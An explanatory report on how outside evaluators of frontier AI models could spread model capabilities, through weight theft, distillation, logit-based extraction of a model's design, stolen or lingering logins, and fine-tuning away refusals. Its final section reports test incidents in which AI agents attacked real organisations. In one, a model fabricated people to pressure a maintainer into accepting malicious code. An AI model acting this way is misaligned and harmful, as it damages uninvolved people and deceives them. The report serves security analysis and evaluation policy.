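# How to keep AI inspectors and auditors from spreading the capabilities they examine

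## What do AI inspectors and auditors get to see?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, and increasingly let outsiders test them too, including small non-profit groups, specialist firms and government institutes. These outsiders often see things customers never do, including unreleased models, versions without the usual refusals, and records of how the company trained them. Anyone who holds such material can lose it, sell it or have it stolen.

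The models in question are frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Training nudges those numbers until the output is good. The final numbers are the model's weights, and they fit in a set of files. Anyone with a copy can run the model without permission and can also train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing requests.

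Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions through an application programming interface (API). Other developers publish their weights. Inspectors of these open-weight models have much less left to reveal, so the risk of inspectors spreading capabilities arises mainly with closed models.

The usual argument for outside testing is about trust. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," says Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created Britain's AI testing institute, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add that a company may not know everything its model could do when other people use it, and that safety staff facing a launch date come under pressure to sign off early. They point to problems that British and American government testers found and developers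 then fixed before release. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, gives overlapping reasons. It says outsiders can confirm a company's results, attack the same question with different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, especially in classified fields where it may not even have the data. Governments also want to see new models early for their own purposes. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), American officials hope to understand a model's security implications before it reaches the market.

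### Who the outsiders are

Private evaluators test what a model can do or how it behaves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, lists the better-known ones. METR measures how far an AI can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. These evaluators typically work under custom, confidential contracts and depend on AI companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

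An auditor checks a company's claims, practices and records against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. Such an auditor would interview staff and ask how the company guards its weights, how it allocates computing power and who decides that a model is safe enough. An auditor can do much of this without access to the model and still learn a good deal about how the company built it. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. They count METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the closest examples, so the same organisation can act as an evaluator one month and as something close to an auditor the next.

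Government institutes do much the same testing as private evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of how it could be used for hacking, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence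 (CAISSI)*.

What a state institute learns may reach other parts of government. The American agreements let evaluators from across government take part and provide for work in classified settings. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried that November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story's concern was independence, but the arrangement also adds to the number of people who might hear about an unreleased model.

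An inspector is an official who verifies compliance with a law or treaty and has a right to look that does not depend on the host's goodwill. International Atomic Energy Agency staff, for example, check nuclear plants. The British and American institutes have no such right. An order from the Trump administration asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The testing framework that followed in August 2026 is voluntary, and the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has also defended a voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

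The European Union has gone further towards making access compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities, and an accompanying Code of Practice commits signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access. Under compulsory inspection, a company could no longer choose a tester it trusts, and under a treaty the inspector might come from a rival state.

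### Three levels of access

"Sufficient access" is a vague term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) tries to define it with three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much background information they get, and how much time they have.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
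|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning; use unfinished and refusal-free versions; switch safety filters on and off | Standing instructions to the model, an outline of the training data, safety measures and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Everything in AL1; train the model further on the tester's own data; see how probable the model rated each piece of its output | Everything in AL1; tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
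| AL3 (white-box) | Everything in AL2; read and change the model's internal values; examine the safety filters directly | Everything in AL2; detailed contents of the training data, how the company selected it, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

To test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, a tester at AL1 sends it a long list of laboratory problems and has a biologist grade the answers. The tester also reads the chain of thought, the working the model writes out before it answers, which can show whether a poor answer comes from ignorance or refusal.

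At AL2 the tester can see the model's log-probabilities as well as its answers. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every candidate. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of those numbers. If a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice problem 30 per cent of the time, a tester who sees only its answers could ask a hundred times and still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the 30 per cent from a single run. This works less well if the model reasons at length first, because each run of reasoning may lead to a different answer. AL2 also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the tester supplies. Fine-tuning on a few hundred worked laboratory protocols might reveal skill that ordinary questions had missed.

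At AL3 the tester can look at activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to an answer. For example, the tester can train a small detector, called a probe, on examples of deliberate and honest failure, then run it while the model works through the laboratory problems. The probe may detect sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) even when the answers alone look like incompetence.

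None of this requires the developer to hand over the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, the model can stay on the developer's servers and send activations back through an API, or testers can come to the company's premises. Their levels are not a settled standard. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but put the raw chain of thought at AL2 rather than AL1. Hurel and colleagues' AL3 also explicitly includes reading the weights, so two parties could sign a contract for "AL3 access" and mean different things by it.

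In early 2026, outside assessors generally had much less access than the top level in the table. Brundage and colleagues found that most had only the access that ordinary users have, and a select few got early or privileged access. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, compared with the 20 business days in the European code. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Government institutes get more access than most assessors. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

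### Helpful-only versions and checkpoints

Black-box access to an ordinary model is mostly safe, but Charnock and colleagues' AL1 also includes a helpful-only version, which no customer gets. This version lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests that a developer gives its model before release, usually along with separate filters. A tester who meets a refusal learns about the safeguards but nothing about the ability underneath. Testers therefore ask for the helpful-only version, which comes closest to showing what a thief could get out of the model. According to NIST, developers frequently supply the American centre with models that have reduced or no safeguards.

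A malicious evaluator with access to the helpful-only version would not need to steal anything. Charnock and colleagues note that someone planning a cyberattack could just ask that version for help. Letting a malicious user chat with it is arguably more dangerous than letting them see the ordinary version's activations, so the depth of access is only a rough guide to its danger.

Testers may also get checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. A test before release often has to use one because the final model does not exist yet. In 2025, AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The company keeps working on the model during the test, so the version it releases may differ too much from the one tested. Information leaked before release is also more valuable to the person who receives it, because nobody outside the company has the new ability yet.

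### What counts as a capability leak

A capability leak occurs when a model's abilities, or the means to rebuild them, spread to people whom the developer meant to exclude or the law bars. The clearest example is theft of the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues also describe "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about the training methods and data to replicate a model or develop a similar one. A useful test for a leak is whether the recipient can now do or build something they couldn't before.

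Many damaging disclosures don't spread capabilities. If an auditor reveals a launch date, the terms of a supply contract or the width of a model's internal layers, the company loses a trade secret and may well sue, but nobody gains a new ability.

Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards does another kind of harm. A jailbreak, for example, is a form of words that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. People who use it can get dangerous help, but from a model they could already reach, which stays on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues stress that a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and that its effect ends with the session. Still, the line between a jailbreak and a leak is thin. Until the developer repairs the fault, a good jailbreak may help a person about as much as a stolen login to a helpful-only version. (The stolen login counts as a leak because it opens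 up a restricted model, though the company can cancel it.) The better reason for separating jailbreaks from leaks is that they call for different remedies. Computer security researchers have long told the maker about a flaw first and published after the repair, and AISI has explored how far this custom carries over to AI safeguards. It would not help with stolen weights, since the developer cannot patch a copy it does not control.

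A training recipe is harder to classify. It covers which data the company used and in what proportions, how it filtered them, how it generated artificial examples, and the order of the training steps. All of that is a trade secret, and much of it is on Charnock and colleagues' list for AL3. Whether it is also a capability depends on who gets it. A rival company with a large data centre and experienced staff might avoid months of failed experiments and end up with a comparable model, whereas someone with only a laptop couldn't use it. It seems right to treat the recipe as a capability leak whenever the likely recipients include someone with the computing power to use it, which is nearly always the case for a frontier developer's recipe.

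That group of recipients may also be growing. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information, and what this would mean for controlling access to them. Most of these tools are far smaller than a frontier model, so the results would not apply directly to frontier models. But as agents get better at this kind of work, a written description gets closer to being as useful as the files.

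Testers can examine a model better if they can fine-tune it and see its activations and details of its training data, but this access also gives a dishonest or careless tester more to pass on. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access could in principle help someone recover parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, describe a standoff in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks and evaluators go without the information they need. Outsiders have trouble judging any particular refusal, because a company avoiding an awkward finding would give the same reason as one protecting a dangerous model.

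The severity of the conflict is still uncertain. Charnock and colleagues think a leak through an evaluator is unlikely and that companies could offer AL2 today using existing protections. They base this largely on how other industries handle confidential material, and much less on trials at AI companies. Hurel and colleagues are more cautious, warning that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that companies disclose too few incidents for outsiders to tell which.

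## How could an evaluator's access spread a model's capabilities?

### Copying the weights

The most complete leak is a copy of the weights, because the developer cannot monitor how the holder uses that copy or shut it off.

Few evaluators could make that copy themselves, since most work through an interface and never reach the files. An evaluator is more likely to help a thief by accident. Hurel and colleagues describe intruders who start with something minor, such as a tester's login, and use it to gain further permissions until they reach the files. Somebody can also leave the files in badly configured cloud storage. (Meta's LLaMA model got out in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers.)

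Hurel and colleagues name state-backed groups and competitors as the main suspects. That seems right, since a frontier model is of little use to a thief who lacks the many specialist chips needed to run it. Hurel and colleagues also cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, which documents dozens of ways to attack weights. Developers face those attacks whether or not they let evaluators in, but each evaluator adds people, laptops and network connections that an attacker could target.

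### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires similar abilities. The developer sends the teacher many tasks, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer then trains the student to produce more answers like those that scored well. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model without permission is a capability leak.

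Black-box access is enough for this, so customers can do it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of them. The figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger:

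| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Other American companies have the same problem. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have distilled its models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed OpenAI's GPT models, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets. The agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy.

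All of these numbers measure traffic, and Anthropic's come from its own count. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. Traffic is also a poor guide to what the student model learned. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, fitting another model's outputs into a training process is a research problem in itself, and researchers have often seen a student get worse. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. These findings are compatible, because a skilled laboratory could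 gain a great deal from transcripts that an amateur would waste. The recipients to worry about are therefore mostly other AI developers.

None of the campaigns in the table went through an evaluator, but an evaluator's account would be a better source for copiers than thousands of fake customer accounts. Claude shows customers a summary of its reasoning, partly to make the text less useful for training. One laboratory sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, to find out which would make Claude reveal the original reasoning. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a tester can read the written reasoning at AL1.

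Safeguards also hinder anyone trying to copy a model's capabilities. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models that its staff thought had weaker safeguards. A helpful-only version would not have posed this obstacle. An evaluator also keeps records of hard tasks, the model's attempts and an expert's grade for each, which together are nearly a ready-made training set.

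Distillers may have more reason to bribe or hack evaluators, who have real accounts, as it gets harder to obtain good text from a model through fake customer accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent.

### What a limit on outputs can stop

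One precaution is to cap how much data can leave the developer's servers during an evaluation.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Suppose an evaluator gives the model 5,000 tasks, lets it try each one 20 times, and gets 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per attempt. The whole evaluation produces two billion tokens, which take up about 8 gigabytes at four bytes of text per token.

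A 10-gigabyte cap on outgoing data would allow the evaluation but stop a thief after 1 per cent of the weights. If the cap reset every month, a thief who disguised the weights as ordinary answers would need 100 months to get them all out. Even with each weight compressed to half a byte, the theft would take more than four years.

The same cap does very little against distillation, because it allows two billion tokens, enough for two million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. If Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges were of that length, they would fill 1.6 gigabytes, a fifth of the cap. Alibaba's 151 million would fill about 600 gigabytes, so the cap would block a campaign of that size. But an evaluator's transcripts could be of far higher quality than Alibaba's, which can make up for some of the difference in quantity. A developer can't fix this by lowering the cap to 1 gigabyte, because the evaluator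 needs the text to do the evaluation.

A cap is also harder to use with white-box access. Suppose the tester wants to export the activations from a single layer, which are 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. Two billion tokens would produce about 33 terabytes, more than thirty times the size of the weights. If the developer raises the cap to let the activations out, the weights could leave the same way. The developer could instead run the tester's probe on its own servers and send back only a score for each answer.

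### Inferring the design from token probabilities

A model's outputs reveal some of its design even to people who never see the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to find a commercial model's hidden dimension, or width, from the probabilities it gave to tokens.

At the last step of its calculation, a language model has a list of internal numbers and has to turn it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of the internal list is the hidden dimension, *h*. Meta's LLaMA models had values of *h* from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The calculation is

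*z* = *W* × *g*

where *g* is the list of *h* internal numbers, *W* is a fixed table of weights with one row per token and *h* columns, and *z* is the list of scores, known as logits. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

The table *W* is the same for every prompt, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns. In a tiny model with *h* = 2, each list is some amount of one column plus some amount of the other. Once an outsider has two lists that are not multiples of each other, every later list is a combination of those two. For a real model, the outsider sends thousands of random prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are independent, and this count stops rising at *h*.

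Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose width they could check. The count rose with each prompt up to 2,048, the true value, and then stopped. (Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list is a perfect combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each further direction contributes.)

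Commercial APIs gave log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but many also let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker could boost an obscure token until it appeared among the most likely, note its log-probability and subtract the boost. The attacker could reconstruct the full list of scores by repeating this for every token in the vocabulary.

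For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. The layers they extracted matched the originals only up to a mathematical transformation that they could not determine.

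OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias. This blocks the 2024 method, but researchers keep finding others. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a way to recover a model's width, depth (the number of layers) and total number of weights, using less information about probabilities than any earlier method for finding the width. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) attack APIs that hide all probabilities but still allow biases. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so adding a bias changes the rounding of the scores, which can change which token scores highest. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, Chen and Gong can recover the exact scores of a pair of tokens from at most 52 token queries.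 Subtracting the highest score before adding the bias is a simple fix, and they give a condition under which it hides the information their method uses.

AL2 evaluators receive log-probabilities as part of the job, so Charnock and colleagues list this kind of reverse engineering among the risks of grey-box access. A competitor would be the most interested recipient, but would get little from it. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the last layer holds 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about 262 million, which is roughly 0.4 per cent of the model, and the rest stays hidden. The model's width and depth give some indication of how much it cost to train and run, and Carlini and colleagues worry that somebody may extend the method to recover more. At present the method exposes trade secrets without passing on the model's abilities, so it seems a weak reason to deny evaluators log-probabilities.

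### Rebuilding the model from what people know

A competitor with enough chips might prefer the training recipe to a copy of the weights, because the recipe also helps with the next model. An evaluator who has read the developer's documents on its data, training methods and hardware could pass the recipe on without querying the model. Hurel and colleagues add criminals and insiders to the usual list of states and competitors who might want it.

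The nearest real example that Hurel and colleagues give involves an employee. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputing centres. Hurel and colleagues say there isn't enough detail to tell whether the theft led anybody to replicate a full model. The effect of a leaked recipe is generally harder to judge than that of a stolen weight file, which either runs or doesn't. A recipe may save a competent team six months or confirm what the team already suspected, and outsiders may never find out which.

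Charnock and colleagues also suggest that an evaluator working for several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience and may never write down, such as which approaches tend to fail. Suppose a tester spends a month with one company and notices that its model improved sharply after the company changed how it graded practice problems. In a meeting at a second company, the tester asks whether its staff have looked at grading. The tester has disclosed no document and may not remember where the idea came from, but the second company now has a reason to use its computing power on a grading experiment rather than ten others.

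Few organisations can do this work, so it is hard for AI companies to avoid sharing evaluators. Britain's AISI, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Seeing several companies' models makes a tester more useful, because they learn what a bad result looks like. A confidentiality agreement can stop the tester from handing over files, but they will still remember what they saw. How much this matters depends on the job. Somebody who only grades a model's answers learns little about how the company built it, while an auditor who interviews the training team may learn a lot. Evaluators probably account for a small part of the knowledge that spreads between AI companies, because researchers also move between them and take much more with them than a visiting auditor could.

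### Misused versions and stolen logins

Much less information has to leave the server when somebody simply uses the model to do harm. Working attack software or a laboratory protocol may run to a few pages, or a few kilobytes of text, which no output cap could catch. The person needs only a chat window and a helpful-only version of the model, and could be a dishonest employee of the evaluator or anybody who gets hold of an employee's login.

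Misuse of ordinary versions gives some idea of the possible damage. Hurel and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a criminal used its public coding tool to automate reconnaissance, password theft and network break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. A helpful-only version would refuse fewer such requests, and anything someone made with it would remain after their access ended.

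Testers who can fine-tune a model can sometimes remove its refusals themselves. Hurel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a cheap form of fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. A developer that withholds its helpful-only version but offers fine-tuning may therefore unknowingly let testers make a similar version, unless it checks their training data or the resulting model.

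A thief with stolen credentials can use any of these routes. Testers usually identify themselves to a developer's server with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The server can't verify that the sender is the tester. Anthropic reports that the proxy services behind many distillation campaigns often use keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. An evaluator's key would be more useful to a thief than a customer's if it gave access to an unreleased model or turned off the safety filters.

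Attackers may also find the evaluator easier to break into than the developer. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar case from August 2025 involving Salesloft, a software company whose chatbot plugged into its customers' Salesforce databases. Attackers went through this trusted supplier, stealing the digital tokens its chatbot used to log in and using them to take large volumes of the customers' data. A small non-profit that tests models from several AI companies could expose those companies in the same way.

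If an evaluation ends in March and the account still works in September, a former employee can keep using it without having to steal a login. Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence. It gives the user time to collect information slowly, in amounts too small to look suspicious, and perhaps to reach a newer model than the one in the contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically. An intruder with a stolen or forgotten login can do whatever the tester could do with it, which at the deepest level of access may include copying the weights.

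### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues' study for RUSI contains the most detailed attempt to match these dangers to particular kinds of access. Their Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026, is a grid with a row for each thing a tester might be able to reach and a column for each thing that could go wrong. The rating in a cell is high if that access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. It is medium if the access helps in a meaningful way, and low if the contribution is indirect or limited. Some cells are blank. Of the rated cells, 13 are high:

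| What the tester can reach | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Jailbreaks |
| The model's internals, to read | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | Manipulation; jailbreaks; weaponisation; access persistence |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
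| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access persistence |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen credentials; access persistence |

Manipulation here means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Weaponisation means using the model's abilities to cause harm.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access, the power to change the model's internals, is the riskiest kind. It has the most high ratings in their table, and somebody who can alter the weights may be able to affect everyone who later uses the model. They rate access to the model's answers and to test results as the least risky overall, but they stress that no kind of access is free of risk and that a minor kind can be the first step towards something worse.

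The conclusion about write access is reasonable, but it covers more than the spread of capabilities. A backdoor, for example, sabotages a model without giving it to anybody. Hurel and colleagues rate write access only medium for model theft. If the concern is a rival or terrorist group acquiring the model's abilities, the important rows are those for reading the internals, training data and the computers that run the model. The danger of write access also depends on the set-up. A tester who fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer deletes afterwards, can't plant a backdoor in the version that customers use.

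Hurel and colleagues count distillation as model theft and rate the risk of theft through a model's answers as medium, which looks too low for distillation. They define a risk as high if the attack would be significantly harder without that access, and it is hard to see how anybody could distil a model without its answers. The rating may be too low because their theft column gives a single rating to copying a file and imitating a model, which require very different access.

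Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification. The study draws on academic research, public reports, three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations. It involved 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier AI companies, and Google supported the work. Relying on informed judgement is a sensible way to begin when companies disclose so few incidents, but nobody has yet checked the ratings against a record of what went wrong in real evaluations.

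The matrix also leaves out access by government regulators and law enforcement. It assumes that the developer has chosen its testers and has a contract or similar agreement with them. An inspector from a rival state might have a national laboratory at home, with the chips and engineers to use a training recipe or a set of transcripts. For that inspector, some of the medium and low ratings would probably have to go up.

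## Has outside access already led to leaks?

No professional evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model's weights. Other outsiders have leaked weights at least twice, and in April 2026 a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors reportedly helped strangers use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. In evaluators' best-known failures, which came to light that summer, the models they were testing attacked real organisations over the internet.

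### Weights that ended up online

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It published the research but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Approved researchers downloaded the files to their own machines. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anybody download the weights. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass it on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but the files kept spreading.

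The public still doesn't know who leaked LLaMA. It could have been an approved researcher or somebody who lied on the application form. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. Meta had not trained the raw models to refuse anything, so there was no refusal training to remove. It is hard to say how much harm the leak did, but Meta offered LLaMA's successor for open download that July, which suggests that the company didn't regard the leak as a disaster.

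A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024. An anonymous account uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and users noticed that it behaved a lot like one of Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

In both cases the developer had handed over the files and was relying on the recipients to keep them private. A leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 5 per cent with five recipients and about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) with 200. Meta probably never had much hope of confining LLaMA to the people it approved. A company that works with five evaluators is in a better position, even if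 each evaluator is no more trustworthy than the people Meta approved.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. These were 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 others. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report of 21 April, a small group of outsiders started using the model on the day it was announced.

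The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord and collected information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group apparently combined this person's access with a guess at the model's web address, based on how Anthropic had named the addresses of earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group knew about the naming from an earlier leak, in which hackers had taken data from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models. The Mercor data may have looked harmless by itself, and an address is normally no use without permission to log in, but combined with a contractor's account it was enough to reach the model.

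The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access extended further. The group said it was motivated by curiosity and reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. It reportedly still had access on 23 April.

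Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation. It is also unclear what work the contractor did, how many people used the model and what they kept. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China had already done so. This is a reasonable guess about what a state could do, but it isn't evidence that one did. Lindner's stronger point was that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and he thought a leak was bound to happen.

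This was a capability leak, because the group could use hacking skills that Anthropic had tried to keep from the public. It was milder than the LLaMA leak because, as far as anyone has reported, the weights were not copied, and Anthropic could shut off an account or change an address. But it is closer than the LLaMA leak to the situation of evaluators, who also hold accounts on unreleased models.

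### Models that attacked real systems

Testers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise. They build a simulated network, hide a piece of data in it (the flag), and tell the model to break in and retrieve the flag. The model works as an agent, which means it chooses a command, sees the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for many hours. The commands run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to be sealed off from everything outside the exercise.

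On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR staff and a colleague later examined the episode for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, the company found six in which a model had attacked real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, all involving test environments that belonged to the security firm Irregular.

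Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. In four runs, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. In the last run, a model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

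Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which raised the total to seven runs. The first search had missed it because a set of transcripts was overlooked. A much wider search, through roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mostly blamed the set-up and said that the models believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the internet was real.

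Irregular had run the same kind of test for other companies. It told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta disclosed a case in August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' cases came from the same issue.

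Accounts differ on what that issue was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario with an unlucky choice of company name. This fits the OpenAI case and four of Anthropic's runs, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). That explains more of the cases than the company name does, because with the controls in place, a model could have picked the wrong target without doing any damage.

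Britain's AISI had its own incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes an exercise in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

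In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

The two sets of incidents had quite different causes:

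| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Left on by mistake | Switched on deliberately, so that models could download tools |
| What the testers told the models | That they had no internet access | Which networks to attack and which to leave alone, but not how they could use the internet |
| Developers' filters against hacking | Off or reduced, at least for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Off |
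| How the incidents came to light | For Anthropic's models, a search of old records, up to seven months later | An alert from AISI's security monitoring, within three days |
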